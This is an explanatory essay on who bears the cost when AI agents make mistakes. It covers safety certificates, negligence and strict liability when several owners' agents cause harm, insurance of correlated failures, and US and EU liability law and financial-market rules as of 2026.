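Safety checks take time and computing power. Suppose a careful booking agent charges $1.10 and makes a $50 mistake on 1% of trips, while a careless one charges $1.00 and makes the same mistake on 4%. With mistakes included, the careful agent costs $1.60 per trip on average and the careless one costs $3.00. A customer who can see only the prices will choose the careless agent. Even at the same price, the careful agent may lose the customer if it answers more slowly, since assistants in the Magentic Marketplace usually accepted the first offer.

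Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates, so that customers can recognise careful agents and pay more for them. In this example, a fully informed customer would pay up to $1.50 extra. Certifiers would need a reason to be strict, because an owner who pays for a certificate may prefer a lenient tester. An insurer that covers the agent's mistakes has such a reason, since it loses money if it is too lenient.

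Certificates do much less if the harm falls on people other than the customer. If the careless agent's mistakes cost other travellers $50 and its own customer nothing, a selfish customer will still choose it to save ten cents. To change that choice, somebody has to make the agent's owner pay for the harm.

### Who pays when several owners' agents cause harm?

Suppose a traveller misses the last train because the railway's agent misread the timetable and the travel company's assistant didn't check it. The traveller then has to pay for a taxi and another hotel. To win a negligence claim, the traveller generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. But both companies may have tested their agents sensibly. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such cases if reasonable care can't eliminate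 the risk of harm to others.

Strict liability would make a company pay even if it had been careful, but a court would still have to decide which company should pay. Splitting the damages equally can leave no company with enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose three companies' agents contribute to an expected loss of $90, and any one company could prevent it by spending $50. If each is liable for a third, each saves only $30 by preventing the loss, so none of them does. A company liable for the full $90 would spend the $50. Companies on a shared platform can agree in advance who will bear each kind of loss, but strangers on the open internet may have no contract with one another.

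Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from company law, under which a firm can be liable as a single body even when many employees contributed to the harm. Unlike a firm, a temporary group of agents has no legal identity or assets, so lawmakers would have to create a legal body for it or make the agents' owners responsible.

Insurance could pay victims when an owner can't, and insurers could charge careless owners more. But agents that share flaws are difficult to insure. If an insurer covers 10,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss in a year, it expects to pay $100,000 that year. It will rarely pay more than $130,000 if the losses are independent, but if one faulty model makes all the agents fail together, it owes $10 million.

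The law was still unsettled in late 2026. In October, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing US law covered rogue agents, and Congress was drafting bills. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues for changing the law to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps, especially for the developers of AI models. Those gaps matter because one developer's mistake can affect thousands of agents with different owners.

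European law gives victims somewhat more help. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The same reasoning might help a traveller misinformed by a railway's AI agent. But the case concerned one company's own product, so it doesn't settle how to divide a loss among several companies.

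The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further on that point. It treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as the traveller's extra hotel bill. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports, but these don't compensate anyone.

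Financial regulation suggests a simpler way to assign responsibility. A US rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the first case under this rule, against the trading firm Knight, whose controls had failed to stop mistaken orders. A similar rule could make whoever connects an agent to a market responsible for checking its orders, even if someone else built the model. It would be easiest to enforce on platforms that license their members, as stock exchanges do, and hardest on networks that anyone can join.
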